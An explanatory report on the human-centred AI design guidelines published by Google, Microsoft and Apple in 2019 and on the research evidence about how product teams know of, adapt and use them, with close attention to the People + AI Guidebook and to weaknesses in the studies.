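# Why industry practice lags behind human-centred AI guidelines

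## What the guidelines ask product teams to do

Human-centred AI is an approach to building products that starts from users' needs and designs the data, the model and the interface to serve them. In May and June 2019 Google, Microsoft and Apple each published advice on how to do this. The advice consists mostly of design guidelines, which are recommendations on how an AI product should behave towards its users. A typical one is that users should be able to correct the product's mistakes. The advice is intended for product teams, meaning the designers, researchers, product managers, engineers and data scientists who build one product or feature.

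Software design manuals existed long before 2019, but AI products raise a difficulty of their own. A "Cancel" button does the same thing every time, whereas a model that recommends films or recognises faces works with probabilities, so it will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can predict exactly when. Designers felt the lack of conventions for this, and one quoted in Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* called AI "the most ambiguous space I've ever worked in".

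### Google's People + AI Guidebook

The Guidebook is the longest of the three sets. It comes from PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google group that, according to Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, started in 2017 and also builds software for inspecting models. The first edition, Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), appeared on 8 May 2019. PAIR wrote it for product managers and UX practitioners, the designers and researchers responsible for user experience, that is, for how a product works for its users. It drew on academic research and on more than a hundred people in Google's product teams and the wider industry. Its six chapters follow the order in which a team develops a product, and each has a worksheet:

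- *User Needs + Defining Success*: which problem to solve, whether AI suits it, and how the team will recognise success.
- *Data Collection + Evaluation*: what data the product needs and where to get them.
- *Mental Models*: how to introduce the system so that users form an accurate idea of how it works and how it will change.
- *Explainability + Trust*: what to explain, and whether to show how confident the model is.
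- *Feedback + Control*: how users can steer the system and help to improve it.
- *Errors + Graceful Failure*: how to find errors and give users a way forward.

*User Needs + Defining Success*, the opening chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook, covers problem formulation, the early decision about which user problem to solve and whether AI should solve it. PAIR often advises teams to leave AI out. AI suits personal recommendations, forecasts and the detection of rare events that change over time, such as card fraud. A fixed rule may work better where people value predictability, where errors have serious consequences or where users need to understand everything the software does. Teams that choose AI then decide whether to automate a task or help people do it themselves. PAIR recommends automation for dull or dangerous work, and assistance where people enjoy the task, are responsible for it or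 face high stakes.

Google PAIR revised the Guidebook on 18 May 2021. The chapters kept their titles, as Google PAIR's *Chapters* shows, but readers could now start instead with one of seven questions, such as how to explain an AI system to users, and go straight to the relevant material. *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, Google's online exercise for developers, introduces the other additions: design patterns, case studies, new exercises and a workshop kit.

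A design pattern is a reusable solution to one design problem, shown with examples of doing it well and badly. Google PAIR's *Set the right expectations*, a typical example, takes up less than a page. It explains that warning users about possible errors may lower their trust in one prediction but lead to more use in the long term, because people who never over-trusted the product are less likely to feel let down by it. It advises teams to make the AI's limits clear, especially when the stakes are high ("Aim for"), and not to imply that unreliable technology works perfectly ("Avoid").

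The workshop kit is meant to help a team apply such advice to its own product. Google PAIR's *Workshop Facilitator's Guide* describes sessions lasting from one hour to two days. On the first day of the full version, the team chooses up to five "critical moments", points where users could gain or lose trust in the system, and writes down the user problem in each. On the second day, it audits the product's errors, explanations, controls and feedback, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The facilitator also needs three to five hours to prepare. That is a considerable amount of time for a team with a launch date.

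Google PAIR's *Case Studies* contains five studies. Four come from Google's own teams (Photos, Flights, the children's reading app Read Along, and the comment filter Tune) and one from BenchSci, which makes a tool for biomedical research. PAIR describes them as work done "with or in the spirit of the Guidebook", so some of the teams may not have used it.

The next revision responded to generative AI, models that produce text, images or other content. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Çakmakli, 2024) announced rolling updates in January 2024, and Google's *People-centered AI*, a session at that year's developer conference, taught from the "recently updated" Guidebook. Slides dated 22 May in *Scaling Responsible AI for Generative Models* (Meier-Hellstern, 2024) still show six chapters, but *Mental Models* had become *Mental Models + Expectations*, and *Data Collection + Evaluation* had become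 *Data + Model Evolution*. The second change fits a time when many teams had stopped gathering training data from scratch and instead built on a pretrained model, which someone else, often another company, had already trained and which the team used as it was or with small changes.

By August 2025 the Guidebook also appears to have had five short principles, based on a copy in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a page on a website that collects such lists. They cover giving users the right degree of autonomy, fitting the AI to real-world behaviour, adapting to feedback, making AI that improves work and play, and treating safety as continuing work, a subject that had no chapter of its own in the 2019 Guidebook.

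### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Microsoft's list is far shorter, with 18 guidelines. Amershi, Weld and colleagues presented it in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* in May 2019 at CHI, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. They had collected about 168 candidate recommendations from companies, public articles and research papers, merged them into the 18, and tried the result on practitioners. Each guideline is a short instruction that starts with a verb, and the list is divided into four groups by when the guidelines apply.

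| When | Guidelines | What the product should do |
|---|---|---|
| At first use | 1–2 | Show users what the system can do, and how reliably it does it |
| During use | 3–6 | Act at a moment that suits the user's task; show information that bears on that task; respect social norms; avoid reinforcing unfair stereotypes |
| When the system is wrong | 7–11 | Be easy to call up, easy to dismiss and easy to correct; do less, or ask, when unsure what the user wants; explain why it acted as it did |
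| Over time | 12–18 | Remember recent interactions; learn from behaviour; change cautiously; invite detailed feedback; show what effect a user's action will have; offer overall settings; announce changes |

Microsoft supplements its list of 18 guidelines with a Design Library, which holds examples and patterns for each guideline, and a Workbook, which a team goes through together while planning a product. Microsoft asks teams to use the Workbook to decide which guidelines to prioritise and how to implement them. A product that leaves several guidelines aside may therefore still be following Microsoft's advice, even if it scores lower against the full list.

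### Where the companies agree and differ

Apple announced its guidance at its developer conference in June 2019. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, found no references or data in it and concluded that it rested on Apple's own design experience. Half of the guidance covers what a system takes in from users, such as feedback and corrections, and the other half covers what the system gives back, including its mistakes, its level of confidence and the choices it offers.

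Wright and colleagues counted 113 guidelines from Google, 59 from Apple and 18 from Microsoft, and sorted them by topic. All three companies told teams to plan for errors, collect feedback, let users control how the system uses that feedback, set realistic expectations and explain results in terms that help the user. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned users' expectations and mental models, while Google gave far more space than the others to training and data. Only Apple covered calibration, the step in which a user helps to adjust a feature to themselves, and it asked that this be quick and that users never have to repeat it.

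Google's total of 113 includes chapter titles and bare headings such as "Numeric", so the gap between 113 and 18 reflects both the documents' layout and the amount of advice they contain.

The companies' guidelines conflict on some details, so a team that reads more than one set still has to decide for itself. Apple tells designers not to ask for both positive and negative feedback, while the first form of feedback Google suggests is a thumbs up or thumbs down. Apple also generally prefers to hide low-confidence results. Google PAIR says that showing a few of them can either reassure users that the system has missed nothing or lose their trust, and it advises teams to test which happens.

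### What a team must change to follow them

Some guidelines need little more than careful writing. Microsoft's first guideline, "Make clear what the system can do", uses the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps in walking and running but cannot track cycling or sleep. The designer can explain this in an introductory text on the first screen. This requires an accurate list of supported activities from the engineers, but no change to the model.

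The second guideline, Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, is worded almost like the first but requires much more. In its examples, the same tracker may miss steps on hills and stairs, or count the movement of a swing as walking. A team can't write that warning until someone has tested the tracker in those conditions against a reliable count of the real steps. If the interface shows a confidence level for each result, the model's scores must also match how often it is right. Reassuring users without those measurements could lead them to rely on the product where it fails.

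Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* advises teams to let users report unwelcome system behaviour and to "use that feedback to improve your model" as well as the user's experience. In Google's worked example, a film app, the team must also record which suggestions viewers accept or reject, whether they finish the films and why they turned a suggestion down. Those records have to reach whoever trains the model. The interface should then acknowledge the report and, if possible, tell the viewer how the system will respond. Designers cannot promise a particular response without knowing how the engineers will use the data.

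With "Weigh false positives & negatives", also from Google, most of the work lies out of the user's sight. A false positive is a wrong yes and a false negative a wrong no. In the running app that Google PAIR invents for its examples, the model commits a false positive when it suggests a run the user does not want, and a false negative when it leaves out one the user would have enjoyed. How much each error counts depends on the reward function, the formula by which the model tells right predictions from wrong ones. A fire alarm that stays silent in a fire does more harm than one that sounds for nothing, so the two errors should not carry equal weight there. The choice shows up in two measures:

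precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a runner would like 20 of the local routes. A model tuned for precision suggests 10 routes, of which the runner likes 9, so its precision is 90% and its recall is 45%. A model tuned for recall suggests 30, of which the runner likes 18, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 90%. The first model rarely annoys the runner with a bad route but leaves out more than half of the good ones, while the second suggests nearly all of the good routes, along with 12 bad ones. Changing the screen's layout will not remove this trade-off, so the product team has to decide which error users would rather live with and build that decision into the model.

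Google PAIR wants designers, product managers and engineers to choose the reward function together and agree in advance what counts as failure. Under one of its sample rules, the team checks the model if users reject more than 20% of suggestions on average. Such joint decisions are hard to reconcile with separation of concerns, the common practice of dividing software work so that designers specify the interface and engineers build the system behind it without sharing details.

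Microsoft's guidelines can also require this hidden work, although the comparison by Wright and colleagues makes it look peculiar to Google. They filed 31 guidelines under the model and its training data, of which 30 came from Google, one from Apple and none from Microsoft. But they sorted by topic, and a guideline on another topic can still require work on the model. They put Microsoft's "Mitigate social biases" under fairness and "Learn from user behavior" under the collection of feedback, yet a team would struggle to satisfy either without working on the model or its data.

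### Advice, principles, rules and law

Design guidelines are voluntary. For example, Google Design, the company's design publication, introduced the Guidebook as a source of "tactics and advice".

Ethics principles are a company's public statements of its aims. Google's *AI Principles*, for instance, commit it to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. This commitment gives a designer little help in writing an error message. Internal rules bind employees. Google (2025) describes policies on design, safety and prohibited uses, and checks before and after launch meant to keep products in line with its principles. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act apply to a company whether or not it agrees to them.

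Responsible AI guidance consists of principles, checklists and tools on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Design guidelines cover some of the same topics but not all of them fully. Google PAIR, for example, calls its own advice on fairness incomplete and refers readers to other sources. Research findings about one kind of guidance therefore may not apply to the other. Teams that neglect a fairness checklist do not necessarily neglect advice on error messages, though the causes may be similar.

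### Five steps of uptake

Uptake is what a team does with guidance, and it has five steps. With the advice on feedback, the makers of the film app might go through them as follows.

1. **Knowing of it.** Someone on the team has heard that the Guidebook exists.
2. **Consulting it.** A designer opens it while planning the recommendations page and finds the pattern on feedback.
3. **Adapting it.** The team turns the general advice into a decision about its own product: a "not for me" button under each film, with a choice of reasons.
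4. **Building it into the product.** Designers add the button, and engineers store the answers and use them to change later suggestions.
5. **Checking the effect.** The team measures whether unwanted films stop coming back and whether viewers find more that they like.

A team can stop after any of these steps, so evidence about one step proves little about the next. A count of visitors to the Guidebook's website, for example, is evidence about the first two steps but cannot show whether anyone built the button. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had yet examined whether and how practitioners use such guidelines. The finished product is no more reliable as evidence of uptake, since a team may add the button because a competitor has one, without opening the Guidebook.

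## How widely guidance is used, and how well this is known

Product teams appear to know more about responsible AI guidance, and to use more of it, than they did in 2019. The main evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), a review of 161 studies. Most of the studies concern fairness, privacy, explainability and similar topics. Design guidelines such as Google's and Microsoft's make up only a small part of the guidance covered, so the findings may not hold for them.

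### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases by keyword and looked for work from other disciplines in databases such as PubMed, where they checked only the first 300 results of each query. Finally, they followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. A paper qualified if it was peer-reviewed, had appeared between 2018 and August 2025, and contained evidence that researchers had gathered from people who work on AI in industry. These criteria excluded papers that only present a new tool, consultants' surveys, and anything companies know about their own teams but keep private.

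Interviews are the most common method in the collection, appearing in 106 papers with 27 participants on average. Surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combine methods. Only three papers include contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people while they do their normal work, and only two include controlled experiments.

These methods are better suited to explaining what teams do than to counting how many do it. An interviewer can learn that a team rewrote a fairness checklist, and why, but 27 interviews can't show what share of the industry's teams did the same. A survey can, if its respondents resemble the industry. To find out whether a guideline changed a product, researchers would normally have to compare teams that had the guideline with similar teams that didn't, and very few of the 161 papers have a design that allows this.

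Deng and colleagues describe a change around 2022 and 2023. In papers from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Researchers in these studies often brought a tool to the session, and many participants had never heard of it. In more recent papers, participants more often said they already used such tools and had adapted public ones to their own way of working.

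Fairness toolkits are software packages, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, that help a team test whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about them, while studies since 2023 describe practitioners using them to audit products. Deng and colleagues report that documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets at some companies, and that there are new posts for responsible AI specialists. Their examples of guidance that practitioners have taken up include Google's People + AI Guidebook.

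### How far to trust the trend

So many separate studies point the same way that the direction of the trend is believable. Its size is much harder to judge.

One difficulty is that the literature has grown. Of the 161 papers, 107 appeared in 2023 or later and 54 in the four years before. Deng and colleagues cite a list of papers for each claim and describe no weighting by sample size or quality. Even if practice had not changed, more papers from the later period would describe teams with an established process for fairness than from the earlier one.

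The participants have changed as well. Several early studies asked developers with no special role in responsible AI what they knew about it, while some recent ones recruited specialists. Smith and colleagues (2025), for instance, found that many practitioners had built dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, but according to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners specialise in AI fairness. Such specialists are likely to have some way of testing for it. As companies create more specialist posts, researchers will find it easier to interview specialists, and the average participant will seem better informed even if ordinary product teams are not.

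Most of the studies, apart from a number published in 2025, deal with predictive models, such as those that score loan applications or recommend films. The evidence of wider adoption therefore comes mainly from a type of product that many teams have since moved on from. Deng and colleagues write that it is unclear whether findings about documentation, accountability and expertise carry over to generative AI.

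A better test would put the same questions to the same kind of people at two dates. A few studies come close to this.

### Comparisons over time

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the usual starting point, and it predates both Google's and Microsoft's guidelines. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. Later authors date the study to 2019 because it was presented at CHI in May of that year. The researchers recruited by snowball sampling, asking their contacts to pass an invitation on to colleagues, and also advertised the survey in online forums.

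For *Technical challenges and perception* (2023), Marie Oldfield repeated an earlier survey of practitioners to find out what had improved between 2019 and 2022. The call for respondents went to more than 2,000 people, and 21 answered. Of these, 45% said that they prioritised fairness, 40% did so moderately or a little, and 10% did not. Respondents gave fairness a higher priority than in the earlier survey, and Oldfield wrote that this could indicate "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritise fairness". Deng and colleagues quote that remark as evidence of growing awareness.

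The gap between the two surveys is weak evidence. Oldfield's survey had 21 respondents, so the 95% margin of error around a figure of 45% is about 21 percentage points in either direction, even assuming a random sample, which this was not. With 267 respondents, as in the survey by Holstein and colleagues, it would be about 6 points. Oldfield ran no statistical tests. Half of Oldfield's respondents also came from companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas very large companies were well represented in the survey by Holstein and colleagues. Small and large companies may differ in how much they care about fairness, so company size alone could explain the gap.

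The dates do not fit either. Deng and colleagues date Oldfield's survey to 2024, the year of the journal issue, but the journal received the paper in September 2022, so the survey cannot reflect any change that began in 2023.

Other answers in the same survey suggest the opposite. A smaller share of Oldfield's respondents than of the earlier ones considered fairness when collecting data. The share with metrics for monitoring fairness was about the same, at a low 30%. Oldfield concluded that "very little has changed" overall, but later wrote in a blog post, *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (Oldfield, 2023), that matters had become worse since 2019. The sample can support all of these readings, so it does not settle which is right.

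Interviewing the same people twice avoids comparing two different groups. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) reports 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues describe the second round as a follow-up with the same 26 practitioners. That number matches neither of Vaast's totals and may refer to the people who took part both times. Deng and colleagues report that these practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whether or not they had much experience of responsible AI work.

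Vaast interviewed the same people three years apart, so a change of sample can't explain why their answers differed. But by the second interviews they had three more years of experience in the job, and the arrival of ChatGPT had put the risks of AI in the news. Vaast was also studying how developers deal with moral dilemmas, not whether they use guidance. The interviews can support the claim that developers took ethics more seriously in 2023, but they can't show whether anyone had read any guidelines.

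Some of the other work relies on practitioners' memories. Deng and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which practitioners reported becoming more aware of fairness or transparency since they began working on AI. Most people learn about their field as they work in it, so a developer who started in 2015 could truthfully have said the same in 2019.

Deng and colleagues also contrast two studies of fairness checklists led by Michael Madaio. In 2020, checklists were rarely part of practitioners' daily work. In 2024, Madaio and colleagues described data scientists and product managers who changed the items on a checklist and fitted them into their existing tools. However, the 2020 study was about designing a checklist with practitioners, while the 2024 study was about adapting one to a team's circumstances. The later study therefore shows how some teams adapt checklists, but not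 that doing so has become common.

### What executives report

Surveys of senior managers are larger. The most relevant to company guidelines is by Jacques Bughin (2024), who surveyed more than 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues, respondents broadly agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies, which Bughin saw as progress compared with earlier studies. They also agreed that these policies were hard to put into practice. Organisations struggled particularly with the guidelines published by major technology companies, largely because the advice did not correspond to specific stages of development.

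That complaint may apply less to the Guidebook, whose chapters follow the order of product development. Still, Bughin's evidence suggests that a company can know about and approve of published guidance while its teams are unable to turn it into product decisions.

Consultancies have found a similar gap between ambition and practice. In EY (2025), 72% of executives said their organisations had "integrated and scaled AI" in most or all initiatives, but only a third of companies had the protocols needed to follow every part of EY's responsible AI framework. In an earlier survey by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2022), 52% of respondents said their organisations had a responsible AI programme. In 2025, BCG reported that most organisations applied responsible AI only in a "surface-level manner". Both firms sell advice on responsible AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

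Academic researchers have surveyed companies on a similar scale. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions about their governance, their technical safeguards and the barriers they faced. It has a much wider geographical spread than most interview studies. However, the unit is still the organisation, so a bank with a responsible AI programme would count as one organisation with a programme even if only five of its fifty product teams followed it.

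Executives also can't report as reliably on the later steps of uptake. They know whether their company has adopted a policy, because they or their colleagues signed it, but they are less likely to know whether a designer consulted the Guidebook before drawing an error message, or whether engineers had time to build the design.

### Who takes part, and what they leave out

Nearly all of this research depends on volunteers. Oldfield points out that people who answer a call for a survey on fairness may already be motivated to work on it, which would make the industry look more diligent than it is. Fear of exposure adds to this bias. Holstein and colleagues approached teams whose products had received bad press for unfair behaviour. Many contacts declined, often because they worried that their company's name or trade secrets would leak, so the teams with the most to hide are the most likely to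 be missing from the research.

The title of a survey evidently affected who replied in Oldfield's research. Besides surveying practitioners, Oldfield ran a second survey on public perceptions of AI, with 101 respondents. Some practitioners refused the first survey, saying that their company might not like them to answer it, but took the second, which contained some of the same questions. Among the small group in the second survey who worked on AI products, 84% said that they considered fairness during development. Oldfield found this group's answers more positive overall than those in the first survey, but the group is far too small for firm conclusions.

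Most of the evidence is also self-reported, and researchers seldom watch people work or inspect the product. Managers may give a flattering account without meaning to. In 2021 BCG surveyed senior executives at 1,034 organisations, each with at least 2,000 employees. According to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, 55% of them rated their responsible AI programme as more mature than it was. If executives with direct responsibility for AI misjudge their own programmes this often, a statement that a company "has guidelines in place" deserves some caution.

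The participants are mostly Western, but the exact share is unclear. Deng and colleagues give two figures for the share of papers with participants from the United States, 130 of 161 (about 80%) in one passage and 38.42% in another. They do not explain the difference, so neither figure is safe to quote on its own. Only nine papers had participants from Asia. Several of the studies of Asian practitioners found enthusiasm for technical progress and little concern for responsible AI, which participants often attributed to companies that valued innovation over ethics. In Europe, by contrast, practitioners often said they had learned about privacy and security from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A trend found mainly among American and European teams may not hold elsewhere, and some of it may reflect new laws more than any guideline.

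Some researchers also work for companies of the kind they study. About 20% of the papers have at least one author from industry. The 2018 fairness study has five authors, four of whom were at Microsoft Research, and the 2026 review has nine, five of whom are there. Microsoft also publishes one of the main sets of design guidelines. Researchers in industry can get access to teams that would turn an outsider away, which matters because contacts in this field often distrust academics. But they may find it awkward to report that their employer's guidance goes unread. The review gives persistent problems as much attention as progress, so it does not read like publicity. However, its authors had all published papers that met its criteria, so they were partly assessing their own work.

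### Which steps the evidence reaches

The studies differ in which of the five steps of uptake they can say anything about. The table sets out the main ones.

| Study | Who answered | What the answers cover | Step of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | 267 practitioners | How teams deal with fairness, and what help they need | Building and checking, but for fairness work in general, whether or not guidance prompted it |
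| Oldfield, first survey | 21 practitioners | The same questions, some three years later | As above |
| Oldfield, second survey | 101 people, about a fifth of them working on AI products | Whether they had heard of one regulator's guidance | Knowing |
| Vaast | AI developers, in 55 interviews in 2020 and 43 in 2023 | Moral dilemmas at work | Knowing of the issues, though not of a particular guideline |
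| Bughin | More than 1,000 executives | Company policies, and difficulty in applying published guidelines | Knowing and adapting, as seen from the top |
| EY, BCG and *Responsible AI in the Global Context* | Executives and organisations | Programmes, protocols and governance | None at the level of the product team |
| Madaio and colleagues | Practitioners working with a fairness checklist | How they changed it to suit their work | Adapting |
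| Yildirim and colleagues | Practitioners interviewed about the Guidebook | How they use it | Consulting and adapting |

The studies cover the early steps best. Those that cover building and checking include any fairness work, so a team could report a fairness metric without having read a guideline. None of the studies follows a single recommendation from a guideline to the finished product.

None of these figures is a count of the product teams that use the Guidebook or Microsoft's list. The interviews by Yildirim and colleagues show how practitioners use the Guidebook, but not how many do. The share of teams that use it is unknown and would be difficult to work out.

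Calculating the share of product teams that use the Guidebook would require knowing how many teams exist and how many of them use it. No public register lists product teams, and their number changes whenever a company adds an AI feature to an existing product or disbands a team. Teams that use the Guidebook are also hard to count, because anyone can read it online without giving a name or employer. Site visits don't measure how many teams use it, since many visitors may be students or researchers, and one consultant might apply the advice on behalf of ten teams. Other teams may follow the advice without knowing it, because their company copied parts of the Guidebook into its own design manual.

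The answer would also depend on what counts as use. The share of teams using the Guidebook could be large if one member having heard of it is enough, but very small if the team must have changed its product because of it and then measured the result. Two surveys with different definitions could report very different percentages and both be right.

In the second survey, however, Oldfield asked about a specific document, the guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. Of the 101 respondents, 70% did not know of it. Among the 28% who did, only 11% thought it adequate, and 86% knew of no other guidance on explainable AI. More than three quarters of the respondents were in technical professions, so the figures are discouraging for anyone who publishes guidance. But only 19% worked on AI products, and the rest had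 less reason to look for such advice, so the share of product teams that knew of the document could have been considerably higher.

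## How teams use the People + AI Guidebook

Yildirim and colleagues conducted the most detailed study so far of how people use a design guideline. They interviewed 31 people about their work with Google's People + AI Guidebook and presented the results at CHI in April 2023. The interviewees used the Guidebook to design products, teach colleagues, agree on vocabulary and win arguments. Many wanted help it did not give, above all with deciding what to build.

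### The people interviewed

The participants worked on 23 product teams at 14 organisations: nine large companies, four startups and one non-profit. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google. They were 16 UX designers, four UX researchers, eight design managers and three product managers, and their products included search and recommender systems, fraud detection, medical diagnosis and CV screening. Yildirim and colleagues could not recruit any engineers or data scientists, although some participants said that co-workers in those jobs also used the Guidebook.

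Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked participants to describe a recent case in which they had applied the guidance, and to share anything they had made with it, such as worksheets, slides or their own design patterns. These documents are stronger evidence than survey answers, because a team that can show its own version of a guideline has clearly adapted it. The study relies on participants' memories for the later steps of uptake.

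Only people who had used the Guidebook on an AI project could take part in the study. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, those people's contacts, LinkedIn and Twitter. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate uptake, and it favours enthusiasts. Someone who had read one chapter and given up would have qualified but had little reason to volunteer, and all 31 participants said they had become advocates of the Guidebook. Google said in 2021 that over a quarter of a million people had used the first edition, but this is not a reliable estimate of uptake, because it included students and Google did not define "used".

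PAIR, the Google team that publishes the Guidebook, also carried out the study, with Google funding, and the lead author was an intern at Google Research. Two of the five authors had helped develop industry guidelines, for which the paper cites the Guidebook, though neither conducted interviews. Google's legal department helped review and approve the manuscript. These ties are a reason to discount the praise somewhat. The complaints are easier to believe, since Google had no motive to exaggerate them. Yildirim and colleagues noticed no difference between participants inside and outside Google, which is mildly reassuring, but with groups of 16 and 15, only a large difference would have stood out.

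Most of the 23 teams built products that rank, predict or classify. A year later, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) objected that existing guidelines did not account for models that produce new content. Participants' comments on particular chapters and examples may therefore not apply to generative products. Their disagreements with colleagues over priorities probably depend less on the kind of model.

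### Teaching, shared vocabulary and borrowed authority

Most participants said that the designers and product managers around them knew little about AI. Seven had no experience of it themselves and used the Guidebook to learn. Among the others, six gave talks based on the Guidebook, including one to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and three used its chapters as the outline of an internal course. Most participants had first heard of the Guidebook from a colleague or someone else in their profession. The researchers also found many of their participants by word of mouth, so it may be less important among users in general.

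Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own AI guidance, usually as playbooks, documentation sites or slide decks, and used the Guidebook as a benchmark. Some compared it with other companies' guidelines and with academic papers. One design lead used the Guidebook's patterns to specify components for a design system, the set of ready-made interface parts that a company's designers use to build screens. A chatbot component, for instance, was meant to give users the right expectations of the chatbot. This can spread advice widely, because designers who use the component follow the guideline without having to read it.

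Participants saw this rewriting as unavoidable. A UX designer in medical diagnosis said that however good the Guidebook might be, the team would still have to "pick and choose what is relevant for us". Several participants then had trouble making colleagues aware that the rewritten version existed.

The Guidebook also helped people from different disciplines understand each other. A designer of business analytics software said that colleagues sometimes used the same term for different things, or different terms for the same thing, and considered a common vocabulary one of the Guidebook's greatest benefits. For example, a data scientist uses "confidence" for a number the model produces, while a designer may take it to mean how sure the user feels. One design manager ran a workshop on the chapters with engineers and data scientists and reported that they found it "incredibly useful". The study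 included no engineers, so this is the manager's impression of their reaction.

Seven participants cited the Guidebook to support their design recommendations. A product manager said that without shared principles, discussions about a feature come down to personal preference, and that tying a recommendation to a published guideline makes "a stronger pitch". All four UX researchers used the Guidebook as a kind of literature review. When one of them presented interview findings, the data scientists first asked how far the findings could be generalised, and the researcher could answer that the Guidebook and the academic literature agreed with them.

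Citing the Guidebook as an authority can end an argument before anyone has checked that the guideline holds for the team's product. On some points, such as whether to show users the model's confidence, the Guidebook tells teams to run their own tests.

### Managers and designers

Yildirim and colleagues noticed that managers described the Guidebook as a strategic resource, while individual designers and researchers described it as a tactical one. This is probably because their jobs differ. Design and product managers are responsible for what a whole team knows, how its disciplines work together and which projects it takes on, so they use the Guidebook to teach and to argue for human-centred AI in general. A designer has one feature to finish and needs to know how to word an explanation or where to put a correction button. Often the project already includes a model, and one UX designer said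 that many projects came "pre-baked with machine learning", which left few chances to ask whether to use it at all.

The division is far from strict. Yildirim and colleagues identify participants by number and list their roles, so readers can count who reported what.

| What participants reported | Managers (11) | Designers and researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving talks based on the Guidebook | 2 | 4 |
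| Using it to build an internal course | 1 | 2 |
| Teaching themselves, with no experience of AI | 1 | 6 |
| Citing it to support design recommendations | 1 | 6 |
| Using it to judge whether AI suited a problem | 1 | 4 |

Relative to their numbers, designers and researchers were about as likely as managers to give talks and build courses, even though teaching a whole organisation sounds like strategic work. They were more likely than managers to cite the Guidebook to support a recommendation, which fits their position, since people with little authority of their own have more need of a published source. These patterns are tentative because the numbers are small and the interviews were too open-ended to guarantee that everyone had the same chance to mention each use.

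### Solving design problems

Most participants recalled a case in which the Guidebook had influenced a product decision. They relied mainly on the chapters about mental models, explanations, feedback and errors. Teams typically drew the user's journey, the steps a person takes through the product, and looked for points where an error or a loss of trust was likely. Many teams then held a workshop on a single topic, such as explanations, to work out a solution.

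One design lead used a grid to decide how much explanation, feedback and control a product's users needed. The grid covered the model's confidence, the quality of its data, the risk from false positives and false negatives, and how familiar users were with the system. Some healthcare projects rated poorly on every factor, so the team gave users plenty of all three.

*Explainability + Trust* was the chapter participants mentioned most, perhaps partly because they used "trust" for several problems. Some had users who did not understand what the system could do and ignored its suggestions. Others had users who understood what it was supposed to do but did not believe it could. A few meant that the results were biased or incorrect. A clearer introduction might win over users who don't understand a feature, but if its results are wrong, users are right to distrust it and the team needs to fix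 the model. Seven participants described difficulties with bias, and Yildirim and colleagues considered the advice on bias in industry guidelines, including the Guidebook, too general to help much.

Participants also used the opening chapter and the worksheets to formulate problems. A UX designer on a medical diagnosis product asked each team member to fill in a worksheet separately, stating who would use the product, what for, and what they would gain. Although the team members had been working closely together, they had different ideas of what the product was for, and the exercise gave them a reason to discuss it. In other teams, the guidance helped people decide whether a problem needed AI or only a simple rule.

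Participants often believed that the Guidebook had improved their products, citing higher adoption, more satisfied users and faster task completion. They may well be right, but a product can gain users for many reasons, and six participants found it hard to measure how much the guidance had contributed. A UX researcher wanted to know what other teams considered "good enough" for launch.

### Where the Guidebook stopped helping

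Few participants used the chapter on data. Yildirim and colleagues mention three, who were concerned about bias in machine translation, speech recognition and CV screening. When the interviewers asked the others directly, most said they worked with pretrained models. Only three of the 20 designers and researchers had helped collect the initial training data, and most dealt with data only after launch, when user feedback came in. Skipping the chapter is understandable, but it also covers evaluation, and a team that has no say in how a model is trained still needs to know how well it works for its own users.

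Participants who had helped select training data seemed more aware of possible bias and harm. They may have learned this from the work, or sought it out because they already cared.

Nearly everyone used the design patterns, but many complained that the examples were too few, too focused on consumer products and too rarely taken from real life. The Guidebook illustrates its patterns with three invented apps, for running, identifying plants and learning. A designer in medical diagnosis wanted examples from medical imaging, because medicine was too broad a category. Examples from closely related products can also mislead. According to a designer of conversational AI, a voice assistant that is unsure should repeat what it heard and ask the user to confirm, while a chatbot should offer several options. This makes sense because a person can scan four options on a screen but has to listen to them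 one at a time.

Most participants collected their own examples. One who worked on personal healthcare devices studied home energy products to see how they handled automation. Others mocked up good and bad versions of their own product, following the Guidebook's format. One design lead sketched four approaches to feedback, from a screen with no feedback option to one that clearly explained what the feedback was for. Several participants had no good way to share such collections with other teams. Madaio and colleagues described similar rewriting in their 2024 study of fairness checklists, so design guidelines are not the only advice that needs adapting.

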